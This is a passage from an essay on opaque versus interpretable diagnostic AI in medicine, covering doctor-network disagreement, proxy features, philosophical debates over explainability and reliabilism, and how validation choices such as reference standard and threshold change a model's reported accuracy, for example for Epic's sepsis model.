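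The best reply is that a hospital can measure the overlap without knowing what the network responds to. It can record the shadow and the network's result for patients with a known diagnosis, then count how many of those with both the shadow and a positive result have the disease. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, made a similar measurement with whole radiology reports. They used chest X-rays from patients who had also had blood tests for heart strain or damage, and predicted the blood results first from the radiologists' reports alone and then from the reports together with a network's output. For each of five networks, the reports and the output together predicted the blood results better than either did alone.

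Such measurements work well for a common sign but not for every combination of findings, because twenty findings, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways. A statistical model such as logistic regression can pool information across the combinations, but *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (2024) points out that the usual versions need every test result for every participant, whereas doctors often order a second test only after seeing the result of the first.

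Knowing the factors behind each diagnosis can show that the doctor and the network relied on the same finding, but only data can show that two different findings are independent. If the doctor relied on a blood test and the network on an X-ray, for example, both might still detect advanced disease easily and miss early disease, which would make their results dependent.

### When the doctor and the network disagree

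If the doctor sees no shadow but the network flags the patient, and the two are independent and equally accurate, their findings cancel out. The probability of disease goes back to 10%, as if neither had examined the X-ray.

Radiologists often disagree with an AI system's positive findings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system as they interpreted 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists agreed with the AI system on 97% of the scans it marked negative but only 84% of those it marked positive. In the first year, they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. Agreement rates don't show who was right, and a radiologist who sees no clot where the system flagged one needs some way to decide whether it is there.

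Two radiologists who disagree can point to the scan and give reasons. One may notice a vessel that the other overlooked, or recognise that an apparent clot is only blurring from the patient's breathing. In the study by Krause and colleagues, retina specialists found some cases only by discussing their disagreements. If a network outputs only a score, doctors who disagree with it cannot discuss the reasons behind that score in the same way.

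*The Deception of Certainty* treats a conflict between doctor and system as the philosophical problem of peer disagreement, in which two equally competent judges reach different conclusions and must decide how much weight to give each other. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reports the argument that doctors are liable for a system's mistakes but cannot justify overruling it, because it offers no reasoning to refute. Opponents answer that the output is only one part of an assessment, and that doctors already rely on MRI scanners without being able to explain how they work.

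The comparison with MRI shows that a doctor can reasonably use a machine she doesn't understand. But a scanner produces a picture for her to interpret, while a diagnostic network supplies the interpretation. The network is more like a laboratory test that returns "positive". Doctors often know which drugs or conditions can cause a false result on such a test, but they have no similar list for a network when the factors behind its diagnoses are unknown.

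Statistics can help the hospital set a policy. If it follows up 100 patients whom the network flagged and the radiologists cleared, and 30 turn out to have a clot, it has good reason to send such scans to a second radiologist. A doctor treating one of these patients can often order another test, which may settle the diagnosis even if she doesn't know the network's or the radiologist's reasons. If no such test exists, or the patient can't wait for it, she can judge only by how often the network has been right in similar disagreements.

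### Patients who lack what the model relies on

A model may rely on a proxy for the real cause of a disease, and a doctor who knows this can spot the patients for whom the proxy fails. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built an example from simulated data so that they knew the true causes. Their model estimated the probability of kidney disease in hospital patients from age, smoking, high blood pressure and insulin prescriptions. In a test on 100,000 simulated patients, it had an AUC of 0.80 and was well calibrated.

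The insulin prescription had the most influence on the model's predictions, although insulin does not cause kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes causes both the disease and the prescription, and the model had no record of who had diabetes. The model's estimate would therefore tend to be too low for a patient with diabetes who does not take insulin. A doctor who saw only the probability would have no reason to raise it without knowing that the model relied on prescriptions. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explanations let physicians adapt a prediction to the patient's circumstances. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote holds that opacity matters insofar as it hinders joint decisions by clinicians and machines or makes it harder to ensure that a model works for new patients.

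Subgroup results could make up for much of this loss. A hospital could test the model on diabetic patients who are not on insulin, find that it underestimates their risk, and give doctors a corrected figure. But someone would first have to suspect that this group was different and collect the missing diagnoses. The reason to suspect a difference would come from knowing which factors the model uses.

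An uncertainty estimate would not help in this example. The model receives the same inputs for a diabetic patient who does not take insulin as for a non-diabetic patient of the same age, smoking status and blood pressure, so its risk and uncertainty estimates would be the same for both. Uncertainty estimates work better when a patient's unusual feature appears in the model's input data.

### Markers and causes

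A doctor who learns that a patient is at high risk will want to know what to change. Carriero and colleagues, following the statistician Galit Shmueli, distinguish three aims of a statistical model. Description summarises patterns in data, such as which characteristics are more common in people with a disease. Prediction estimates an outcome for new patients. Explanation identifies causes, and so what would happen if someone intervened. A diagnostic network predicts, and a list of the factors behind its predictions describes patterns in its training data, but neither explains what causes the disease.

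In the simulated example, a doctor who mistook the description for an explanation might stop prescribing insulin. This would do nothing for the patient's kidneys and would probably make the diabetes worse. She might also conclude that smoking is harmless, because it had the least influence on the predictions. In the simulation, smoking does cause kidney disease, but it does so by raising blood pressure, which was already an input to the model.

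Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014), in *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, describe another of their studies, in which they predicted hospital readmissions. A negative cocaine test raised a patient's predicted risk. The team investigated and learned that clinicians seldom ordered the test unless they suspected drug abuse. An order for the test therefore reflected a doctor's judgement that the patient was vulnerable, which was not recorded elsewhere. The test result was a useful marker of risk, but changing it would not have kept anyone out of hospital.

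The team could ask about the factor only because they could see it, and with an opaque model they might never have noticed it. But the factor alone was misleading, and they learned what it meant from how clinicians worked. Carriero and colleagues emphasise that their warning applies equally to fully transparent models. Opacity hides a clue about causes, but establishing a cause requires a randomised trial or another study designed for that purpose. More accurate predictions or narrower confidence intervals cannot replace such a study.

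For many diagnoses, this loss is small. Once a network has correctly identified diabetic retinopathy, doctors can choose a treatment based on trials in patients with that disease, whichever pixels drove the output. The loss is greater when a model predicts an event such as readmission, which can have many causes. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) make a similar distinction in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*. They accept that a list of influential features may be enough to communicate a risk, but argue that justifying an intervention requires a mechanism or an account of what would happen if something were different.

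### Reasons for the patient

Patients and their families may want reasons even for a prediction that is usually right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers disputes over whether to withdraw treatment that doctors believe can no longer help. These disputes often arise because the hospital has not been open about the patient's prognosis, or about whether it is withdrawing treatment because of futility or scarce resources. An unexplained prediction that the patient will die could deepen the family's suspicion. They cannot tell whether it rests on failing organs or on an outdated entry in the medical record, so they could not point out such a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also suggests that greater accuracy may outweigh the lack of transparency. This advantage is substantial, because a wrong prediction could end treatment for someone who would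 have recovered.

Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, argue that a treatment decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits the patient's values and the patient can see that it does. Two people with the same 30% risk of cancer might reasonably choose differently, one wanting a biopsy at once and the other preferring to wait because she fears complications. A heat map of the scan wouldn't help either much. They need to know how likely the disease is, how often such results are false alarms, and what each option would involve.

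A doctor can use good statistics to give honest reasons for her recommendation, but they don't give the patient a way to challenge the particular prediction. The patient can ask for a second opinion or another test, but without knowing the factors behind the prediction, she can't show that it depended on something untrue about her. Even if the factors were available, some patients would be less able to use them than others. *A critical look into artificial intelligence and healthcare disparities* (2025) notes that less literate patients ask fewer questions about their care and may not challenge a doubtful decision.

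### Finding and repairing an error

If the hospital in the cocaine example started testing everyone on admission, a negative result would no longer indicate that a doctor had been worried. A model that relied on negative results as a sign of risk would then overestimate the risk for many patients. Engineers who knew the model used this factor could remove it on the day the policy changed. If they didn't know, they would have to wait until the predictions went wrong and then search through everything that had changed in the hospital.

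Engineers can sometimes repair a model without finding the source of the error, by monitoring its accuracy and retraining it on data from recent patients when it declines. This takes time because they must wait for those patients' outcomes. They must also test the retrained model from scratch, because it may have new faults even if its overall score is the same.

The same limits apply to Krishnan's antidiscrimination problem. Subgroup results can show that a network misses more disease in black patients than in white patients, often more reliably than a doctor could by inspecting individual outputs. They do not show whether the training set had too few black patients, their images were of lower quality or doctors had mislabelled their images more often. Each cause calls for a different remedy. *A critical look into artificial intelligence and healthcare disparities* argues that explainable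 models let developers find and correct biases from limited training data. Readable factors did reveal that one pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

However, a factor that looks wrong may make a model more accurate. Carriero's simulated model gave older patients a lower risk of kidney disease, although age raises the risk in the simulated population as a whole. The model had learned only from hospital patients. Older people are in hospital for many other reasons, so kidney disease was more common among the younger patients there. If an engineer changed the effect of age to match the whole population, the model would become less accurate in the hospital. But if a general practice planned to use the model, leaving the effect unchanged would be a mistake, because the hospital pattern would probably not hold there. Knowing the factor would let the engineer anticipate both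 problems, but she would still have to test the model in each setting.

### Learning about the disease

A model that predicts well may have found a pattern that medicine has missed. Bayati and colleagues could check for this because their heart-failure model was a regression with visible weights. It selected 253 of 3,388 items from the patients' records, and the item that most increased the predicted risk of readmission was a low percentage of lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. Earlier research had linked this to poor outcomes after discharge. If the link had been new, researchers would have had a specific hypothesis to test. The associations in Baxt's heart-attack network that departed from clinical teaching suggested hypotheses of this kind.

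That researchers may learn nothing from an opaque network is a weak reason to choose a less accurate model for the clinic, because a patient who needs a diagnosis today loses nothing as a result. Researchers can also study an interpretable model separately while doctors use the opaque one. Anything they find will at first be only an association. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) likewise notes that post hoc explanations do not by themselves establish a biological mechanism or a cause.

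Even an opaque network can show that there is something to discover. Guo and colleagues tested networks that predicted the results of heart-related blood tests better than radiologists' reports did, so the X-rays contained information about the heart that the reports did not. Researchers can look for that information in the X-rays, but they would still have to identify the feature and find out whether radiologists had missed it or had seen no reason to write it down.

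## The dispute over whether tested accuracy is enough

A hospital could accept all these losses and still use an opaque network if it judged the network accurate enough. Writers on medical AI disagree about whether a good test record is sufficient. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, by Blackman and Veerapen, reviews 34 papers that argue about whether clinical AI must be explainable, found by searching six databases in May 2024. The papers reached no consensus, and opinion did not shift toward either side over time. Luciano Floridi and the philosopher Alex John London kept coming up as leaders of the opposing camps. Floridi wants to add explicability to the four usual principles of medical ethics, which are autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. London puts accuracy above explanation and argues that evidence-based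 medicine already does the same.

### Remedies that worked before anyone knew why

London's 2019 argument starts from Aristotle's comparison of two people who give advice about diet. One has learned from experience that chicken keeps people healthy but can't say why. The other knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. Aristotle thought a full science of medicine would include both kinds of knowledge, but he preferred experience if a person could have only one, because it is more useful in practice.

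Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing how. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

Plausible theories have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer to try to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because people who took the supplements developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who did not. London concludes that a well-tested result is often more secure than the theory meant to explain it.

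These cases show that a good theory can't replace a test, but not that knowing the factors behind a network's output adds nothing once the test is done. The surgeons were wrong about cancer, whereas a finding that a network relies on a hospital's marker would be about the network itself, and engineers could check it.

London also argues that giving up accuracy can harm patients. Suppose a screening programme sees 10,000 people with a disease each year. It can use an opaque network with 90% sensitivity or an interpretable model with 87% sensitivity and the same specificity. The interpretable model would miss 300 more of these people every year. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh this risk. He limits the argument to fields where people know little about the underlying causes, such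 as medicine, and would not apply it to bridges.

London thinks a diagnostic system needs more than a high score on stored images. Regulators should limit each system to the specific tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopt it, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as their practices change. The 2016 results for the retinal network came from two collections of stored photographs, so they would meet only a small part of this standard.

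### Reliability as a reason for belief

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a clock across a room is therefore justified in believing the time she reads, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They use the example of an imagined system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI gives the right dose most of the time, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing its next result without knowing how the system reached it.

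A good record can also come from luck. Computational reliabilism therefore compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that has happened to do well so far, and holds that the next results of the reliable system are more likely to be right. To tell the two apart, users need evidence beyond the record itself. Durán and Jongsma take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

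- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** They check whether a result reflects the core features of the model or an artefact, such as a poor simplification.
- **A history of successes and failures.** They consider how well the methods used to design, build and run the system have worked before.
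- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the system and its results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma focus most on expert knowledge, partly because the same product can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. For example, they say the reliability of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, differed between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

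Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, regroup the indicators under technical performance, the scientific practice behind the system, and debate among the people who would use its results. They illustrate the value of debate with a machine-learning system from BenevolentAI that identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the BenevolentAI team then advised caution for those patients. The debate improved the recommendation without anyone having to examine the system's inner workings.

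Computational reliabilism gives less guidance on how reliable a system has to be. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs have scientific value more often than not. If only correct answers count, that standard is far too low for diagnosis, since a program that declares every patient free of the disease can meet it when the disease is uncommon. A hospital also has to decide which process it is rating, because a single output belongs to many processes, some more reliable than others. The network in the running example detects the disease in 90% of all patients who have it, but in only 40% of the few tested who have the unusual form. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It is the reference class problem again, and computational reliabilism does not solve it.

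Durán and Pozzi themselves raise two further difficulties. First, a system may make rare but grave errors, such as classifying a patient with cancer as healthy. Such an error would hardly change the system's overall reliability, but doctors might reasonably wonder whether to keep using it as before. Second, a hospital seldom has every relevant indicator, so the few it has may carry too much weight, which they call the "tyranny of the few".

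### Does an explanation only move the question?

Suppose a network classifies a mole as melanoma, and a second program reports that the mole's size, shape and colour led to this result. Durán and Jongsma ask why anyone should believe the second program's report. The program might be biased or leave out variables that mattered. A third program could check the second, but the same question would arise about the third. They conclude that transparency moves the problem of opacity from one program to the next without solving it.

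This is a strong objection to relying on untested post hoc explanations, which can misrepresent the model. It has little force against a short decision tree, which people can follow without a second program. Engineers could also stop the regress by testing the explaining program. They might train 100 networks to rely on a known shortcut and count how often the program identifies it. If it succeeded 95 times, that record would be a reason to trust its next report, just as dose-AI's record is a reason to trust its next dose.

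Transparency and reliability are therefore less opposed than the regress argument implies. Durán and Jongsma come close to accepting this when they propose transparency as a further indicator of reliability. They call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, and they acknowledge not having worked out how the two fit together.

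### The commentators and the reply

Several philosophers published commentaries on the article. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say the commentators shared doubts about whether computational reliabilism is a real alternative to transparency and whether it is sufficient for trust. Durán and Jongsma reply that it offers degrees of trust, depending on which indicators are available and how strong they are. The list of indicators is also open, and they agree that uncertainty estimates, which Thomas Grote had brought up, could be added. But without a fixed list or any weights, two hospitals could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a system is reliable, and the theory would give them no way to resolve the disagreement.

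Grote and another group of commentators also pointed out that nobody had settled how much weight an opaque system should have in treatment decisions. Durán and Jongsma agree, and they agree with a third commentary that doctors need not become programmers. But they expect doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good enough. Doctors can do some of this without knowing the factors behind the output, for instance by examining the patient or noticing that a photograph is blurred.

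Grote later compared three responses to opacity and judged that building interpretable models from the start was more promising than reliabilism or post hoc explanation.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable system's result alone tells a doctor what to do, even if she should believe it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first, but they weigh the risks differently. Reliability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for action. This is not an argument for transparency, however, because knowing that the baby's heart rate had raised the predicted risk would not settle how to weigh an infection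 against side effects.

### Validation in place of explanation

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a conclusion similar to London's, but mainly because of the weaknesses of existing explanation methods. They argued that hospitals should rely on thorough internal and external validation instead of explanations of individual predictions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, report that Ghassemi's team still considered these methods useful for describing a model's general behaviour. For a single patient, though, a doctor often can't tell whether an explanation makes sense and has to rely on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, she may assume the network has recognised it, when the network may have responded to something else in the same area.

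Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mostly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning. A glucose level in a health record is meaningful to a doctor, who can consider whether it is a sensible reason for the prediction. This does not solve the problem for retinal photographs and X-rays. Even with health records, a factor that looks wrong may make a prediction more accurate, as the effect of age did in the simulated kidney model.

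### From an accurate model to better care

In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue that a more accurate model will not necessarily make patients healthier. Doctors have to interpret a network's output and decide what to do with it, and they may do this badly or ignore the output. A less accurate model could therefore lead to better care if doctors used it well.

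Suppose doctors working alone find 80 of 100 patients with a disease. An opaque network flags 18 of the 20 they miss, and an interpretable model flags 15. If doctors distrust the opaque network and follow only half of those flags, they find 9 more patients. If they follow four-fifths of the interpretable model's flags, they find 12 more. They then find 89 patients in total with the more accurate system and 92 with the less accurate one, provided that neither leads them to drop a correct diagnosis of their own.

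Research on algorithm aversion gives some reason to expect doctors to reject advice from opaque systems. People with expertise in a task often reject a program's advice even when following it would give better results, especially after seeing the program make a mistake. According to the studies that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite, this is more likely when the program seems opaque. They argue that developers may therefore have reason to choose an interpretable model, even if doctors' preference for one is only a prejudice, because patients gain nothing from a system that doctors won't use.

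Interpretability would need to help doctors tell a model's correct flags from its false alarms, not just make them more willing to follow its advice. Doctors who follow four-fifths of the correct flags may also follow four-fifths of the false alarms. Only experiments with doctors can show whether interpretability helps them tell the two apart.

Doctors also want different things from a system. In interviews that Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe, some practitioners wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible. Others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, and one said it did not have to be very accurate because the pathologist would look at those areas anyway. Someone who uses a system this way may care more about why it marked an area than about its overall accuracy.

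London could accept much of this, since he asks for trials that measure patients' outcomes, and these would include the effects of doctors ignoring or misusing the system. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard accept that opaque systems may bring large benefits, and object only to giving accuracy priority in every case. The two sides disagree most about what to prefer before such a trial takes place. London would start with the more accurate model, while his critics think its advantage for patients is still unknown.

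### How much accuracy does interpretability cost?

The choice between accuracy and interpretability arises only if the interpretable model is less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that it doesn't have to be, particularly for structured data such as laboratory results, where each input already has a meaning. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard report that she would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless developers had shown that no interpretable model could match them.

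Blackman and Veerapen answer with a mathematical argument. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall:

highest accuracy among interpretable models ≤ highest accuracy among all models

This is true of the best possible models, but developers have to use one that their training procedure finds from a limited number of patients. Restricting the procedure to interpretable models may keep it from fitting chance features of those patients, and the resulting model may be more accurate on new ones. A hospital therefore can't use the inequality to decide which of two actual models is better.

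Any accuracy lost by requiring interpretability has to be measured for each task. On the French retinal photographs, the 2016 network had much higher specificity than an earlier system with about the same sensitivity. But Rudin points to image-reading networks whose developers added interpretability constraints without losing much accuracy. If an interpretable model and an opaque one are equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to choose the opaque model.

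### Is a network like a pill?

Aspirin contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a network's inputs depend on the scanner, the lighting and the habits of the staff, even when its weights stay the same. Blackman and Veerapen quote a similar objection to London. Researchers often expect drug trial results to hold in ordinary practice, but a network can fail at another hospital in the same city. The objection includes the example of a retinal network that had outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

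The difference is partly one of degree, because patients' bodies vary too. London notes that patients in the clinic often differ from those in drug trials, and that doctors must judge how age or other illnesses might change a drug's effect. But doctors often know what to look for with a drug, such as poor kidney function when the kidneys clear it from the body, whereas it is harder to predict which changes will matter for an opaque network.

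Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor performance elsewhere is a fault of the algorithm and its training data, and that an explainable model can have the same fault. They argue that hospitals can detect it if developers are open about how they built and tested the system. This works for recorded differences, such as patients' ages or the type of camera. The Thai hospital could not have learned about its lighting problem this way unless someone had recorded the lighting during development.

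The analogy also conflates two kinds of ignorance. Nobody is sure how lithium acts on the brain, but a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient led her to do so. If people like her patient were rare in the trials, she can take this into account. With an opaque network, nobody knows which facts led to the diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare her patient with the people in the training data. That would help if the patient were unusually old, but not with the diabetic patient who takes no insulin, because the network's developers may have had no record of who had diabetes.

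London's best reply is that doctors' judgement is also opaque. When a doctor weighs a patient's other illnesses, she relies on associations in her brain that nobody can inspect, and an equally qualified colleague might reach a different conclusion. People also make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. Blackman and Veerapen add that about half the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and that by some estimates up to two-thirds of patients receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. If all this is acceptable in medicine, it may seem unfair to demand more of a neural network.

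A network is easier to test and correct than a doctor, because a hospital can run it on 10,000 stored cases and count its errors, which engineers can then try to fix. But a network used in 200 hospitals can repeat the same error in all of them, whereas doctors differ from one another, so one radiologist's bad habit harms mainly her own patients. Cinà and colleagues argue that AI needs more oversight than other medical interventions partly because it can spread so quickly. They also argue that using treatments without understanding them isn't desirable just because doctors already do it, and that developers should build transparent tools if doing so isn't too burdensome.

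### Can validation keep people in control?

Cinà and colleagues call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because hospitals can have both. They accept that explanation is no substitute for thorough testing, but they worry that clinicians could lose control even of well-tested systems. If doctors cannot understand why a machine makes its recommendations, they may end up merely carrying them out, and nobody would be in a good position to notice when the machine went wrong.

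They also see practical uses for explanations before and after a trial. Trials are slow and expensive, and many include patients who don't resemble those in ordinary practice. Developers who know which factors a model uses could reject a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Once a model is in use, a doctor who sees that it treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless could disregard its diagnosis and report the problem.

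This argument supports explanations only if doctors can use them to recognise errors. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which clinicians struggled to distinguish accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. A hospital can control a network in some ways without explanations. It can audit the network's errors, change its threshold, let doctors overrule it, or switch it off.

Blackman and Veerapen conclude that the arguments for explainability count strongly against opaque systems that make decisions on their own, but not against those that advise a clinician. The distinction is useful, but if the clinician approves every recommendation without checking it, the system is making the decisions in practice.

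### Reliance and trust

Durán and Pozzi distinguish reliance from trust. Reliance is the expectation that someone or something will perform as it should. Trust is reliance plus what philosophers call an "extra factor", such as the other party's goodwill or commitment. To illustrate the difference, they note that people are disappointed when a car doesn't start but feel betrayed when a friend reveals a secret. Patients rely on a doctor's competence, but they also trust her to act in their interest.

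Philosophers disagree about what trust requires beyond reliance. On an affective account, the trusted person must be moved by the fact that someone is counting on her. On a normative account, she must have an obligation that she can be blamed for breaking. A network has no goodwill and cannot bear blame, so on either account it is a mistake to speak of trusting it. On a rational choice account, the other party only has to be likely to do what is expected. A network could meet that condition, but critics say that this is just reliance.

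In 2021, Durán and Jongsma argued that reliability justifies "trusting" a system's results, by which they meant believing them. In Durán and Pozzi's terms, the same evidence justifies reliance rather than trust. More patients in the test set or a narrower confidence interval would give better grounds for relying on the network, but would not give it the goodwill or obligation that trust in this sense requires.

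Durán and Pozzi also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. Either can exist without the other. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications, and her patients probably trusted her because they did not know this. Likewise, patients' confidence in a diagnostic network is not evidence that it works.

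One account that Durán and Pozzi describe places trust in the people who design and develop an AI system, not in the system itself. Doctors and hospitals can also make commitments to patients, and some of London's conditions depend on such commitments. A hospital that tested its network last year may have good grounds for relying on it today. But whether patients can trust the hospital depends partly on whether it will retest the network when it buys a new camera, and stop using the network if the results are poor.

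## Tests on patient records, before and after release

A hospital that wants to check a network, before buying it or after changing cameras, usually tests it on the hospital's records of patients with a known diagnosis. Researchers test diagnostic AI this way most often because it is cheap and quick and exposes no patient to the model's mistakes. The 2016 test of the retinal network is an influential early example. Like every such test, it depended on choices about the cases, the reference standard and the threshold, which can make a model look more accurate than it will be in a clinic.

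### Choices that flatter a model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic medical records, supplies a model that predicts sepsis. It scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, with higher scores meaning a higher risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the model's second version on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. With the definition of sepsis most common in research, the AUC was 0.89. But 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Fewer than 3 in 1,000 of them had sepsis, and most such patients are easy to score correctly. Among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

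The choice of reference standard made a similar difference. Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three official definitions of sepsis, which require different signs and treatments.

| AUC of the same model | Surveillance definition | Medicare quality definition | Research definition (Sepsis-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Patients admitted from the emergency department | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

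A company could truthfully advertise 0.94 and a critic could truthfully report 0.69.

Testers can also make a model look more accurate by leaving out patients it handles badly, as with the unreadable retinal photographs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same version at four US health systems. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the team excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. At the University of Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. The team then set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

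If developers choose the threshold after seeing the test results, they can pick the one that happened to work best on those patients. Gulshan and colleagues fixed their thresholds in advance to avoid this. But a threshold fixed at one hospital may not suit another. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems needed thresholds of 14, 29, 35 and 37. Michigan, which needed 14, would have missed many more cases with a threshold of 37.

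When a model keeps issuing new scores, testers have to decide which ones to count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compared two methods on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The usual method counts each stay once. For patients who developed sepsis, the team used the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. For the second method, the team checked hour by hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

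Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method selects scores using the time sepsis began, which a doctor at the bedside doesn't know. It also ignores false alarms early in the stay of a patient who develops sepsis days later. Dutta and colleagues found a smaller gap. When they scored each prediction separately over an eight-hour period, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.84. The hospitals in Dutta's study had retrained the model on local patients, while those in Tuttle's had not. Tuttle's method also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which is probably a harder test.

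An overall figure can also hide a group for whom the model works poorly. In Tuttle's study, the AUC was 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher partly because the model's scores separated older patients from younger ones, who seldom get sepsis. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged about a third of those over 69 but fewer than 1% of those under 34 at the threshold Epic suggested.

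### Accuracy at other hospitals

Models are usually less accurate at hospitals other than those that supplied their data, but the drop varies widely. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies of neural networks that diagnose from medical images. Over 80% of the 86 algorithms did worse on external data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* In another set of 77 radiology studies, performance fell by 6% on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 4% to a loss of 44%.

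Newer reviews of single diseases show the same spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* pooled 29 studies of models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease. The average sensitivity was 92% in the 20 studies with only internal tests and 90% in the nine with external ones. For the external tests, the 95% prediction interval, the range where a new study's sensitivity would be expected to fall, was 32% to 99%. The two groups of studies tested different models, so the small gap between the averages is weak evidence of how much sensitivity any one model lost in external tests.

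*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists results for individual models. One that diagnosed Parkinson's disease from speech recordings had an AUC of 0.98 in its internal test and 0.78 on speakers from other collections. The AUC of another, which used molecular markers, fell from 0.83 to 0.72. But the accuracy of a model that used brain scans rose from 96.4% to 98.2% when it was tested at a hospital in India.

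A model may score higher at a new clinic without having passed a harder test. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of models for a cancer of the eye, describes one whose AUC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at another clinic. The review suggests that growths may have turned cancerous at a different rate there. The patients at the second clinic may also have been easier to tell apart.

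Many models are never tested externally. In the lupus review, 31% of studies included an external test, and *Accuracy of Machine Learning Algorithms Based on Electroencephalogram in Sleep Apnea Detection* found that the vast majority of studies in its field had none. The label "external" is also unreliable. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* examined 80 studies of AI for dealing with drug-resistant infections and counted 36 as externally tested, including those that used later patients at the same hospital. Seven other studies described their tests as "external" or "independent" when the researchers had only divided a single data set at random.

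Published external tests may also give too favourable a picture, since developers have less reason to publish poor results. Independent researchers can run their own external tests of widely sold products.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used penalized logistic regression rather than a neural network. It multiplied each input by a weight, added up the results and converted the total into a risk, with a penalty to keep the weights small. Someone with the formula could follow the calculation, so any opacity came from secrecy rather than complexity. Outside researchers complained that the model was proprietary. Epic replied, as TechTarget reported, that the full formula and list of inputs were available to administrators at its customers' hospitals.

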